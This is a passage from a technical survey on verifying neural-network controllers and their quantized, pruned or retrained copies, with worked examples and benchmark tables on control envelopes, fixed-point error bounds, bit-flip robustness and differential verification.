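The second case study is vertical collision avoidance, with networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. Jeannin and colleagues had earlier proved an envelope for this problem, and Teuber and colleagues reused it. They assumed that the intruder flies level and that 6 to 40 seconds remain before a possible near mid-air collision, and they left out the advisory "clear of conflict". The result depends on the previous advisory:

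| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
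| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one of the unsafe cases, the pilot is already climbing on the system's advice when the network switches to advising a descent. Six seconds later, the aircraft are in a near mid-air collision. The table gives the time taken to list every faulty region, but the first counterexample usually came much sooner, sometimes within five minutes.

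The two "safe" rows cover only the decisions made after those two advisories. Once the system advises a climb, for example, the next decision falls under one of the unsafe rows. When the intruder was also climbing or descending, a partial search found counterexamples even for the first two rows.

The third network steered an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it flew 30,000 evaluation steps without a crash, and Teuber and colleagues expected it to be safe or nearly so. In a 4.1-hour analysis, N³V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space and produced 72 regions with concrete counterexamples. The evaluation had missed them because it drew gusts uniformly at random, so dangerous sequences of gusts almost never occurred.

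Prebet and colleagues got similar results for highway driving. The verifier found 14,917 counterexample regions for their first network. In 1,000 simulated runs with a lead car that brakes hard, the network crashed 996 times, although every run started in a state from which braking would have prevented a collision. Adding a monitor or a shield built from the same envelope prevented all the crashes. They then trained a smaller network with more emergency braking in the simulator. It passed all 1,000 test runs, but the verifier still found 11,059 counterexample regions, and simulations started from these regions produced thousands of crashes.

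### Comparison with closed-loop tools

Teuber and colleagues also tried four closed-loop tools on the larger cruise-control network, restricted to 0.009 percent of the states. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds. JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR gave no answer in any configuration tried. N³V took 124 seconds to prove safety for unlimited time. The paper lists this proof as covering 100 percent of the states, but the running time matches that of the retrained network, whose proof leaves out the corner near p = 0.

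This comparison is weaker evidence about speed than it appears. It used 2022 versions of the tools, and JuliaReach and CORA both verified the cruise controller of the 2026 competition within a few seconds. Teuber and colleagues also say that the efficiency of these tools depends heavily on the plant and the input set.

In a more informative experiment, they tried to get an unbounded guarantee from NNV by asking it to prove that no trajectory leaves the invariant in one control step. NNV can't represent the curved boundary 2Bp = v², so they had to leave out a strip of states next to it. With one choice of settings, NNV then "verified" the original network for gaps between 2 and 3, even though that network has known counterexamples. The strip contains the states in which a wrong decision matters most, so an envelope check needs the exact boundary. This is why Mosaic keeps the polynomial constraints.

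### Envelope or original network?

The envelope is practical for checking derived controllers because the engineer analyzes the plant once and can reuse the same formula after every round of pruning or retraining.

The envelope is also wider than a range observed from an original network, and it doesn't reproduce that network's behavior. If the original always brakes early, the envelope still allows a successor to brake late, as long as it can stop. The envelope also doesn't preserve the original's good behavior. In the small plant, u = −2.2x stays within the envelope but turns x into −x at every step, so the state oscillates forever. If an original network brings the state smoothly to zero, it contains information about how to do so that no safety envelope has.

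An envelope check can also reject a controller that is safe in use. For example, suppose a controller for the small plant outputs −0.7x when |x| ≤ 0.5 and zero otherwise. If the state starts within ±0.5, it never leaves that interval, and a closed-loop proof would confirm this. The envelope on [−1, 1] still rejects the controller, because the controller lets the state move from 0.9 to 1.08. The controller passes on the smaller invariant [−0.5, 0.5], where the envelope requires |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.5. But for a real plant, finding an invariant that fits the network may be as hard as the closed-loop proof the engineer hoped to avoid.

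My summary of the trade-off would be that the envelope is the better specification wherever one exists, and for many plants none does.

### Who can supply the model and the invariant?

So far, most published safe envelopes have come from specialists in theorem proving. These envelopes cover vehicles whose motion is simple enough to write as equations, including trains, cars, ground robots and aircraft. The invariant usually has a physical meaning, such as "there is still room to stop".

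Even then, a realistic model requires careful work. The highway model of Prebet and colleagues allows the reaction time to vary, the brakes to deliver less than full force, and the other car to change its acceleration at any moment. The safety condition for following another car has three cases, depending on how hard the follower brakes and whether it would stop before its next decision. KeYmaera X checks the main proof for this situation in about 15 seconds, but people had to find the invariant and guide the proof.

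The proof also applies only to the plant as modelled. By default, the highway simulator's "brake" action lowers a target speed by 5, so a car driving at 10 with a target of 20 speeds up to 15 when told to brake. Prebet and colleagues had to change this setting to make their envelope meaningful in the simulator. They later found 221 simulated crashes that happened despite emergency braking, although their proof rules out such crashes. The simulator's coarse time step caused them, and they disappeared with a finer one.

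Several methods automate part of the derivation. With *CESAR*, the user specifies the controller's possible actions and the differential equations, but leaves blank the conditions under which each action is safe. The algorithm treats the problem as a game and fills in these conditions as permissively as it can. If the stated assumptions aren't enough to make safety achievable, it adds to them.

*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a numerical tool to find the envelope and KeYmaera X to certify it. The tool looks for the largest zonotope S with a matching set of actions such that, from any state in S, every permitted action keeps the plant safe for one sampling period and returns it to S at the end. The state may leave S during the period, which allows a larger envelope. The separate certificate is needed because numerical tools, though fast,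 round their results and run code that nobody has proved correct.

The main obstacle to certification is proving that one zonotope lies inside another. KeYmaera X's general procedure is too slow for this, so the numerical tool supplies a witness that is easy to check. In the small plant, the zonotope for the next state under the original controller was 0.5α − 0.175β + 0.175γ, which has to fit inside [−1, 1]. The witness consists of the three coefficients, and containment holds because their absolute values add up to 0.85, which is at most 1. The remaining 0.15 leaves room for rounding errors in the witness.

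The method is at an early stage. Hellwig and colleagues tried it on a point mass and a jet-engine model, each with two state variables, and checked the containment by looking at a plot instead of running the proof. In the point-mass example, a disturbance can change the velocity by up to 0.1t in time t, but the certified model's error bound is only 0.000001t, so the certificate would not cover the disturbance.

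When engineers don't have equations for the plant, they sometimes train a second network to predict the plant's motion. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) computes invariant sets for such learned models without fixing a control law. Safety on the real machine then depends on how accurate the learned model is.

For plants with few state variables, an engineer can also compute the envelope on a grid. In *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023) start from a table that lists the valid inputs for each grid cell under bounded disturbances. They train a network on the entire table, run it on every cell, and store a correct input for each cell where the network's choice is invalid. Together, the network and the stored exceptions are correct by construction, so no verifier is needed.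 On their benchmarks, this reduced the memory needed for the deployed controller by a factor of about 7,000 on average. But the method requires the full table, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

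## How is a low-precision copy shown to stay within its permitted error?

If a derived controller is a copy that stores its numbers with fewer bits, the engineer has to prove that its rounding errors stay within the error bound ε for every input, so running both networks on sample inputs is not enough.

### Fixed-point numbers

In a fixed-point format with b fractional bits, the stored integer n stands for n/2ᵇ. With i integer bits and a sign bit, the format covers values from −2ⁱ to just below 2ⁱ, so the designer has to reserve enough integer bits in advance. After a calculation, the hardware usually drops the surplus fractional bits (truncation), which rounds the result down by less than 2⁻ᵇ.

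Reserving too few integer bits can be dangerous. The original network for the small plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u computes h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x) and u = −0.7h₁ + 0.7h₂. A format with a sign bit, four fractional bits and no integer bits covers −1 to 0.9375. At x = −1 the network has to compute −x = 1, which doesn't fit. In two's complement, the usual way to store signed integers, the result wraps around to −1. Both neurons then output 0, so u is 0 instead of 0.7, and the state moves to −1.2, outside the safe set. Adding one integer bit prevents this.

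Once overflow is impossible, three errors remain in this network. Truncating the input changes x by up to 2⁻ᵇ, and the stored weight multiplies that error. The stored weight also differs from 0.7, which causes the largest error at |x| = 1. Truncating the final sum adds an error of up to 2⁻ᵇ. The ReLU does not increase the error, because inputs that differ by e give outputs that differ by at most e.

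| Fractional bits | Stored weight | Input error × weight | Weight error | Final truncation | Total bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.078 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.278 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | 0.043 | 0.0125 | 0.0625 | 0.118 |
| 5 | 0.6875 | 0.021 | 0.0125 | 0.031 | 0.065 |

The small plant tolerates an error of 0.5, so three fractional bits are enough. The interval proof with four cells is less precise and permits an error of only 0.15, so an engineer who has only that proof needs a fourth fractional bit in every number.

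The total assumes that all three errors reach their limits together, which may never happen. With two fractional bits the bound is 0.575, but the true error never exceeds 0.275. That copy is safe, though this analysis can't prove it. (Rounding can also make the state oscillate near the target, which is a question of stability.)

### Choosing the number of bits

In a deeper network, each layer receives the errors of the previous layer and adds its own. If every input to a layer is off by at most e, the weighted sum in a neuron is off by at most e times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Let Sᵢ be the largest such sum in layer i, and rᵢ the new rounding error there. The error bound after layer i is then

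eᵢ = Sᵢ·eᵢ₋₁ + rᵢ.

Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues (2023), in *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks*, built a tool called Aster on this calculation. Given a network, its input ranges and a permitted error, Aster looks for the cheapest number formats that are guaranteed to meet the bound. Their small example has two inputs and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(0.1x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 1), h₂ = ReLU(0.2x₁ + 0.15x₂ + 2), u = 0.1h₁ + 0.2h₂ + 0.5.

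The inputs are exact and the permitted error is 0.1. Each layer rounds twice, once after the weighted sum and once after adding the constant. Call these errors r₁ and r₂ in the hidden layer and r₃ and r₄ in the output layer. The output weights add up to 0.3, so the requirement is

0.3(r₁ + r₂) + r₃ + r₄ ≤ 0.1.

(The paper's example uses 0.35, which is the largest sum for the hidden layer, but its general formula gives 0.3. The slip overstates the error here, so it does no harm.)

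If all four results have the same number of fractional bits, they need five, which gives a total error of 0.081; four would give 0.163. In Aster's cost function, an extra bit adds 32 units in the hidden layer's weighted sum, 16 in the output layer's, and about 2 in either layer's result after adding a constant. The weighted sums add more because they contain the multiplications. If each result may have four to eight fractional bits, the optimizer meets the error limit at the lowest total with 4 bits for both weighted sums, 5 for the hidden layer's result after adding the constant, and 7 for the output layer's. The error is then 0.098, and the total falls from 260 to 216.

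For a full network, Aster proceeds in three steps:

1. Interval propagation bounds every intermediate value, which determines the integer bits.
2. A mixed-integer program chooses the fractional bits. The error 2⁻ᵇ isn't linear in b, but b can take only a few values, so binary variables can select one error from a list. Further constraints ensure that rounding can't push a value out of its range.
3. A separate calculation sets the precision inside each weighted sum. Adding p products accurately takes ⌈log₂ p⌉ + 1 extra fractional bits, or ten for a neuron with 500 inputs. Partial sums may overflow on the way, because in two's complement the final result is still correct if it fits its format.

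If the optimization succeeds, the error stays within the permitted bound for every input in the stated ranges.

Lohar and colleagues tested Aster on 18 controllers and found formats for 15 of them with a permitted error of 10⁻³ and for 14 with 10⁻⁵. One of the controllers is a network with 500 hidden neurons that steers a unicycle model of a car. For this network and a permitted error of 10⁻³, Aster took under 50 seconds, while Daisy, an older tool that repeats its error analysis for each candidate set of formats, took over 2.7 hours. The hardware compiler reported 27 clock cycles per output for Aster's code and 178 for Daisy's.

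For the three controllers that failed at both bounds, the computed ranges of intermediate values were on the order of a billion. For one of them, an aircraft network, narrowing the range of a single input from [−133, −129] to [−130, −129] was enough for Aster to succeed. An "infeasible" verdict can therefore result from a loose analysis, and doesn't prove that no suitable low-precision copy exists.

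The solver's tolerance also matters. Rounding errors in 32-bit formats are around 10⁻⁹, but Lohar and colleagues found that widely used industrial solvers have tolerances no finer than 10⁻⁶, so they used one with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵. More generally, a verifier that uses floating-point arithmetic makes its own rounding errors, which can undermine its proofs.

### Taking the error bound from a closed-loop proof

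Lohar and colleagues chose the bounds 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵ because they seemed reasonable for embedded controllers. They had no safety proof for a plant to support either bound. Nexus, the tool by T S and colleagues, provides such a proof by including ε in its closed-loop analysis. It then passes the resulting state ranges to Aster, which generates the code.

Those ranges can be much narrower than the safe set. For the inverted pendulum, the safe set allows cart positions between −0.2 and 0.2, but the analysis shows that the cart stays between 0.07 and 0.11, so Aster only has to guarantee that the error stays within its limit for positions in that narrower range.

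The table lists all 12 benchmarks. Where an entry is a number, Nexus proved the closed loop safe, and the number is the latency of the generated code in clock cycles.

| Controller | Parameters | ε = 10⁻³ | ε = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 60 | 12 | 14 |
| Mountain car | 336 | unsafe | 25 |
| Single pendulum | 775 | 23 | 27 |
| Double pendulum, less robust | 825 | 26 | 27 |
| Double pendulum, robust | 825 | 26 | 28 |
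| Cruise control, 3 hidden layers | 980 | 40 | 39 |
| Cruise control, 5 hidden layers | 1,820 | safe, no code | 63 |
| Cruise control, 7 hidden layers | 2,660 | safe, no code | safe, no code |
| Unicycle | 3,500 | no proof | no proof |
| Cruise control, 10 hidden layers | 3,920 | no proof | no proof |
| Airplane | 13,540 | unsafe | unsafe |
| Rotational actuator | 20,800 | unsafe | unsafe |

Code generation succeeded for five of the seven systems proved safe with ε = 10⁻³, and for seven of the eight proved safe with ε = 10⁻⁵. For the unicycle and the largest cruise controller, the reachable sets were too loose to prove safety.

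The cruise controller with five hidden layers has code for the strict bound (ε = 10⁻⁵) but not for the loose one (ε = 10⁻³) because the inputs had different precision. In the runs with the loose bound, the inputs had only 20 fractional bits, and their rounding error grew too much as it passed through the layers. The runs with the strict bound started with 32. A safe implementation of this controller therefore exists, with its own closed-loop proof at the strict bound. For the controller with seven hidden layers, T S and colleagues attribute the failure to over-approximation, which grows with every layer.

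All these guarantees hold only over a finite horizon. After that, even the error bound may fail, because the state could leave the analyzed ranges and cause an overflow.

### Envelopes that leave no room for error

For a guarantee over unlimited time, *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* by Teuber and colleagues adds an error margin to VerSAILLE, the method that checks a network against a proved control envelope. They found that an envelope can be safe with exact arithmetic but useless for a real controller, because in some states it leaves no room for error.

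Their example is the robot that can only drive forward, at a velocity v with Tv ≤ p, where p is its distance from a wall. At p = 0 the only permitted velocity is zero, so any positive error causes a collision. Stopping the robot earlier only delays the collision. Suppose the control period T is one second and the robot stops at p = 0.1, but an error moves it forward by 0.01 in each period. It reaches the wall after ten seconds, even though a safety proof covering only the first five seconds would succeed.

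To detect such envelopes, Teuber and colleagues describe each control cycle as a game between two players, called Demon and Angel:

1. Angel may change the sensor reading, within a fixed limit.
2. Demon picks an action that the envelope permits for that reading.
3. Angel may change the action, again within a fixed limit.
4. The plant moves, with Angel deciding anything the model leaves open, and the next cycle begins.

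The envelope is robust if Demon, the "good" player in this game, has a strategy that keeps the plant safe forever, whatever Angel does. To prove robustness, it is enough to show that in every state of the invariant set, and for every possible reading, some permitted action remains permitted after any change Angel can make.

The forward-only robot fails this test for any positive error. Letting it reverse solves the problem. Suppose the speed limit is V and the velocity error is at most δ. At the wall, Demon needs a velocity of at most −δ, so that the error can't push the robot forward, and at least −V + δ, so that the error can't break the speed limit. Such a velocity exists if δ ≤ V/2. With a second wall at distance W from the first, the robot must stay at least Tδ away from each, so the envelope also requires Tδ ≤ W/2.

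A network can be unsafe even when the envelope is robust, because it gives only one output for each reading, and that output has to stay permitted under every allowed error. In the small plant, the envelope −1 − 1.2x ≤ u ≤ 1 − 1.2x has width 2 at every state. A controller that always picks the middle, u = −1.2x, tolerates errors up to 1, but the original u = −0.7x tolerates only 0.5. Checking the envelope separately helps the engineer decide whether to change the network or the model when a proof that accounts for errors fails.

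The network check adds the error to the query as an extra input. The verifier then checks whether any state in the invariant set and any error within the limit can together produce a forbidden action. Existing verifiers can handle this query because it still uses the idealized network. If no such combination exists, a precision-tuning tool can generate any fixed-point copy whose error stays within the limit.

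### A margin for the robot and the car

Teuber and colleagues gave the robot a simple formula as its controller:

v = M − 100/(p + 10).

With M = 10, the velocity at the wall is exactly zero, which is safe only if there are no errors. With M = 9.5, the robot backs away at 0.5. If the sensor and the velocity can each be off by up to 0.25, and T = 1, the sensor may read 0.25 at the wall, which gives v = −0.256. The worst velocity error raises this to −0.006, so the robot still moves away. Teuber and colleagues proved this controller safe for distances from 0 to 100.

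A larger permitted error allows faster code. A uniform 32-bit version had a worst-case error of about 0.000005 and took 68 clock cycles. With a permitted error of 0.25, the tuning tool needed at most 17 bits, and the code took 30 cycles.

The cruise-control envelope from the earlier VerSAILLE study is not robust. Its invariant, 2Bp > v², assumes that the follower can brake at exactly the maximum B. Near the boundary, only full braking is permitted, so even the slightest shortfall violates the envelope. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope and proved the revision both safe and robust. One natural repair is to compute the stopping distance for slightly weaker braking. If B is 100 and the error is up to 1, a command of 99 delivers at least 98. At a closing speed of 25, the required gap then grows from 3.13 to 3.19, or about 2 percent.

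The small plant with a weak actuator, |u| ≤ 0.1, has the same flaw. At x = 0.5, the edge of its largest invariant set, the correction must be exactly −0.1. If the action can be off by up to 0.01, the set must shrink to |x| ≤ 0.45. Shrinking the set works here because the actuator can push the state back, which the forward-only robot can't do.

Teuber and colleagues verified four networks, with these results:

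| Network | Verification without error | Verification with error | Code generation | Latency (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous output | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.53 h | 567 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 s | 1 min | 2.01 h | 579 |
| Collision avoidance after "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.73 h | 655 |
| Collision avoidance after "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.82 h | 656 |

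The latencies come from the hardware compiler's reports, not from timings on a physical device. The permitted error was 1.0 for the continuous cruise controller and 0.01 for the one with three actions. The two collision-avoidance networks are the ones the earlier study proved safe under exact arithmetic.

Some networks instead choose among several actions by scoring each one and taking the best. Where two scores are nearly equal, even a tiny rounding error can change the choice, and no level of precision prevents this entirely. The proof therefore has to show that wherever errors could change the choice, every action that might result is safe.

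Mixed precision saved much less for these networks than for the robot. The continuous cruise controller needed formats of 31 and 32 bits even with a permitted error of 1.0. Compared with 32 bits throughout, this saved 3.7 percent of the bits and no clock cycles. The collision-avoidance networks would need 42 bits with uniform precision. The formats are probably this long mainly because of the worst-case analysis, which must bound the errors of over 12,000 parameters in the cruise controller. Teuber and colleagues generated the code with Daisy because Aster is limited to 32 bits and its ranges become too loose in deep networks.

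The method also requires an already proved envelope. Its robustness test can raise a false alarm by failing at a state that is in the invariant set but can't be reached from any permitted starting state.

### When stored weights change

A deployed network can also differ from its verified original if bits in memory flip. An attacker can flip bits with Rowhammer, a technique that accesses one row of a memory chip so often that electric charge leaks in neighbouring rows. A flipped bit can change a weight far more than rounding does. For example, flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight can change it from 85 to −43.

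For the small plant, suppose the weight on h₁ is stored as −0.6875 with a sign bit and four fractional bits. A single flip changes it as follows:

| Flipped bit | New weight | Next state from x = 1 | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.3125 | 1.5125 | no |
| 1/2 | −0.1875 | 1.0125 | no |
| 1/4 | −0.9375 | 0.2625 | yes |
| 1/8 | −0.5625 | 0.6375 | yes |
| 1/16 | −0.75 | 0.45 | yes |

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool that checks whether an input-output property still holds after bits in a network's parameters are flipped. In its threat model, an attacker can alter one parameter anywhere in the network, and the experiments allow up to four flipped bits in that parameter. Trying every possible flip would take too long, so the tool replaces a parameter with intervals that contain all its possible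 values, one for positive values and one for negative. It then computes linear bounds on the network's output over all permitted inputs. If the bounds are too loose, it halves the interval and recomputes them.

If the interval analysis cannot prove the property for some parameters of a ReLU network, the tool checks them with a mixed-integer program. Given enough time, the solver either finds a harmful flip or proves that there is none. For sigmoid and tanh networks, the tool uses only the interval analysis, so it can prove the property but cannot refute it.

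Zhang and colleagues tested 8-bit versions of 45 retrained ACAS Xu networks. They selected 55 pairs of network and property where the property held without any bit flips, then checked each pair allowing up to one, two and four flipped bits. Of the resulting 165 tasks, BFAVerifier proved 14 and refuted 133, while 18 ran out of time. Almost every network tested could therefore lose its property through a change to a single parameter.

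But few parameters were responsible. Depending on the property, interval analysis alone ruled out an average of 98.0 to 99.9 percent of the parameters as possible weak points. A network of this size has about 13,300 parameters, so between a dozen and 270 remain, and an engineer could protect only those. The tool did better on digit-recognition networks, proving 316 of 360 tasks for one architecture with three hidden layers of 100 neurons.

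These results cover the network's inputs and outputs but not the plant it controls. Many of the ACAS Xu tasks concern property 3, which doesn't prevent collisions even when no bits flip.

The problem definition of Zhang and colleagues allows other output conditions, so the condition could be that the output stays in the safe range for the current cell of states. If this held under every permitted flip, the plant would stay safe by the transfer argument, even if the flip happened mid-run. However, BFAVerifier assumes that the network uses floating-point arithmetic after reading its stored weights, so the ranges for a fixed-point controller would also need a margin for rounding.

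## How are pruned, retrained and repaired controllers checked?

Rounding moves each weight by a small, known amount, so a formula can bound its effect on the output. Pruning, retraining and repair have no such limit. Pruning may delete whole neurons, retraining can move any weight by any amount, and a repair is meant to change the outputs. An engineer can still measure how far the new network differs from the original, reuse parts of the original's proof, or find the decisions that made a proof fail and change only those.

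### Subtracting one network from the other

Xiang and Shao join two networks into a single network that outputs their difference. The two networks receive the same input and run in parallel with no connections between them, and a final layer subtracts one output from the other. If one network has fewer layers, it is given extra layers that pass its values on unchanged. Any tool that bounds a network's output range can then bound the difference. Xiang and Shao call the largest difference over a set of inputs the model-reduction precision, ρ.

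If ρ is no larger than the error bound ε from a closed-loop proof on every state the proof covers, the derived controller is safe by the transfer argument. Either network can be the verified one, because the difference has the same size in both directions. In their cruise-control test, Xiang and Shao computed ρ once and used it at all 300 control steps. The difference they found between the large and small networks was about half the size of the lead car's braking command.

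The construction accepts any two networks with the same inputs and outputs, but the computed bound can be much larger than the true difference. Suppose that retraining turns the original network for the small plant into

h₁′ = ReLU(0.9x), h₂′ = ReLU(−0.9x), u′ = −0.6h₁′ + 0.6h₂′.

This controller computes u′ = −0.54x, so on [−1, 1] it differs from the original u = −0.7x by at most 0.16. Interval propagation puts u in [−0.7, 0.7] and u′ in [−0.54, 0.54]. Subtracting these ranges bounds the difference only by ±1.24, because the subtraction doesn't account for both networks having the same input x.

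### Tracking the difference layer by layer

Differential verification carries the difference itself through the layers. Let h and h′ be the hidden values of the two networks, and W and W′ their output weights. Then

u − u′ = (W − W′)h + W′(h − h′).

The first term comes from the changed weights and the second from the difference that the earlier layer passes on. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, use this rule at every layer. In the example it works as follows:

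1. The inputs to the first neurons differ by x − 0.9x = 0.1x, which lies within ±0.1. The same holds for the second neurons.
2. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so h₁ − h₁′ and h₂ − h₂′ also lie within ±0.1.
3. Each output weight has changed by 0.1 in size, with opposite signs. Since h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 1], this contributes at most ±0.1.
4. The new output weights, −0.6 and 0.6, multiply the hidden differences and contribute at most ±0.12.

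The total is ±0.22, close to the true ±0.16 and well within the 0.5 error the plant tolerates. The table compares three ways of computing the bound. Its last column compares the original with an exact copy of itself.

| Method | Retrained network | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract two intervals | ±1.24 | ±1.4 |
| Subtract two zonotopes | ±0.78 | ±0.7 |
| Track the difference | ±0.22 | 0 |
| True difference | ±0.16 | 0 |

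Zonotopes help because both networks share the symbol for x. But each ReLU approximation adds its own error symbol, and these symbols don't cancel even when the networks are identical.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) combines the two ideas in a tool called VeryDiff. It propagates one zonotope for each network and a third for their difference, which starts at zero because both networks receive the same input. If it succeeds, it proves that the outputs differ by less than ε for every input in the given set. This problem is coNP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as proving an input-output property of a single ReLU network. VeryDiff's median speedup over other tools was more than 10× in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5× in the ninth. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, its median speedup over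 α,β-CROWN was more than 300×.

The advantage depends on corresponding neurons having similar weights. If we swap the two neurons of the original network, its output doesn't change, but the layer-by-layer calculation now compares ReLU(x) with ReLU(−x) and gives ±2.8, twice as wide as the bound from subtracting the intervals. A network distilled from scratch has no natural matching between its neurons and the original's, so differential verification is of little use there.

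For networks that choose among advisories by score, such as the ACAS Xu networks, the useful claim is that the original and modified networks choose the same advisory. Teuber and colleagues found that differential reasoning, which bounds the difference between the two networks' outputs, did not help prove such claims, and they argue that the limitation is fundamental. A small difference in scores guarantees the same choice only if the best score leads the others by enough, and finding that lead requires analyzing one of the networks on its own.

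### What can be said about a pruned controller?

A pruned network can be compared with its original by putting the deleted neurons back with an output of zero, so that the layers match in size. Li and colleagues call this zero-padding. In the small plant, deleting the second neuron leaves u′ = −0.7h₁. This differs from the original by 0.7h₂, which reaches 0.7 at x = −1, above the permitted 0.5. The pruned controller is in fact unsafe, because it outputs zero for every negative state and so lets the state move from −1 to −1.2.

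Shamrai (2025), in *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies*, gives a formula that needs no verification tool. It uses the spectral norm ‖W‖ of a weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. Suppose pruning changes layer k by δWₖ. The vector entering layer k can be no longer than the input stretched by all the earlier layers, plus a contribution from their constants. The change adds an error of at most ‖δWₖ‖ times that length, and each later layer stretches the error by at most its own norm. Without constants, the bound is

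‖π(x) − π′(x)‖ ≤ ‖δWₖ‖ · ‖x‖ · (product of the norms of all other layers).

Deleting the neuron removes an output weight of size 0.7. The first layer has norm √2, so the bound at |x| = 1 is 0.99, while the true error is 0.7. That is good for such a simple formula, but the product of the layer norms grows quickly with depth. If six other layers each have norm 2, their norms multiply the error in the bound by 64.

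Shamrai's extension to several pruned layers adds up the single-layer bounds, using the norms of the unpruned matrices throughout. The result is not always a valid bound. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by 1 in each of two layers, and both factors are changed to 2. At x = 1, the output rises from 1 to 4, a change of 3, but the formula gives a bound of 2. Pruning can also increase norms, because some methods adjust the surviving weights to compensate. Even deleting an entry can raise the norm. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), replacing −1 by 0 raises it from 1.41 to 1.62. Using the larger of the old and new norms for each layer fixes the formula, but the bound then can't be computed before pruning. Shamrai reports no experiments and states that the bounds cover the control signal at one moment, not the safety of a trajectory.

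In *Controller-aware Perception Neural Network Pruning for CPS Safety Optimization* (July 2026), Chen, Song and colleagues do include the plant. They prune YOLOv8, an object detector that estimates distances from camera images, and leave the controller unpruned. Pruning makes the estimates less accurate but faster, so the controller can act more often. None of the difference bounds above account for this gain in speed.

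For each combination of estimation error and delay, the method redesigns the controller for that delay and computes the reachable sets. It measures safety by the largest distance between two states the system could occupy at the same step. It tabulates this distance for errors from 0 to 100 percent and delays from 1 to 500 milliseconds, then fits a curve that predicts the distance from the fraction of the network removed. Given a limit on the distance, it picks the smallest pruned model among ten pruning techniques. This made the search up to 148 times faster.

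The result is an estimate, not a safety proof, because the reachability calculation uses the average error over test images. If the sensor in the small plant is exact nine times out of ten and reads too low by 1 the tenth time, the average error is 0.1. If 0.1 were the largest possible error, the next state from x = 1 would be at most 0.57, but the bad reading moves it to 1.2. The measure also ignores where the obstacles are, so a narrow bundle of trajectories can still run into a wall.

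### Certificates that leave out some inputs

The error bound can't be proved if even one input violates it. Li and colleagues regard this as too strict for many applications, so SimCert checks only that the two networks' outputs agree within ε on at least a fraction γ of the input region, measured by volume. It computes linear bounds on the difference between the outputs, then uses Bernstein's inequality to bound the probability that the difference exceeds ε at a random input. Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account, which helps because the difference between a network and its compressed copy usually varies little. In their one-dimensional example, an older inequality guarantees agreement with probability at least 0.139, and Bernstein's raises this to 0.236. Both figures are cautious, since computing the probability directly from the same two linear bounds gives 0.78, but the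 direct computation is harder with many inputs.

The fraction is mathematically guaranteed, but only for an assumed distribution of inputs, such as a uniform one, and a closed loop does not visit its states uniformly. For the small plant, a controller that outputs 1 when |x| ≤ 0.01 and otherwise equals the original agrees with it on 99 percent of [−1, 1]. From x = 1, the state halves at every step and reaches 0.0078 after seven steps. The controller then outputs 1, and the state jumps to 1.009, outside the safe set. A good controller brings every trajectory into the same small region, so an error there matters far more than you would expect from the region's volume.

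SimCert can help rank compressed candidates before an engineer spends time on a proof. A pass-or-fail result doesn't distinguish a copy that fails the strict test on 0.5 percent of inputs from one that fails on 10 percent. But the transfer argument needs an error bound that holds at every state, so even γ = 0.999 can't replace that bound.

### Reusing the old proof

A retrained controller must satisfy the specification, but it need not be close to the original. Cheng and Yan's layer-by-layer method reuses the sets stored in the old proof, and it may still succeed when one layer fails its check. In that case, the engineer computes a new set for that layer and passes it through the later layers until it fits inside one of the old sets or the permitted outputs.

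On the cell [0.5, 1] of the small plant, the original proof stores h₁ in [0.5, 1] and h₂ = 0. The retrained network above gives h₁′ in [0.45, 0.9], so the first check fails. Passing this new set through the rest of the network gives outputs in [−0.54, −0.27], which lie inside the cell's safe range of [−1.6, −0.2], so the retrained controller passes on this cell. Storing sets somewhat larger than the true ones helps, because even a small change to the network can move values outside an exact set.

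Cheng and Yan tested the method on a one-tenth-scale vehicle whose network picks a waypoint from a camera image. They fine-tuned the network four times with the convolutional layers fixed, and verified only the layers after them. Verifying three of the new versions took 4 to 9 percent of the original time, and verifying the other took 38 percent because the original proof had been quick. These figures include only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the total computing time was higher. When the set of inputs grew but the network stayed the same, the checks took 0.2 to 5.3 percent of the original time. The proof concerned the network's output and did not involve the vehicle's motion.

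Exact verifiers produce a different kind of reusable result. They split the problem into cases according to which neurons are active, and most cases end in a contradiction. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) looks for the smallest set of conditions that causes each contradiction. In the original network for the small plant, the two neurons can't both be inactive, because x and −x can't both be negative. In a larger network, this fact would rule out every case where both are inactive, whatever the other neurons do.

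When engineers compress the network, MUC-G4 first checks whether each stored contradiction still holds. If so, it skips every case that contains the contradiction; otherwise, it searches those cases again. A completed search therefore proves the property for the compressed network as rigorously as a proof from scratch would.

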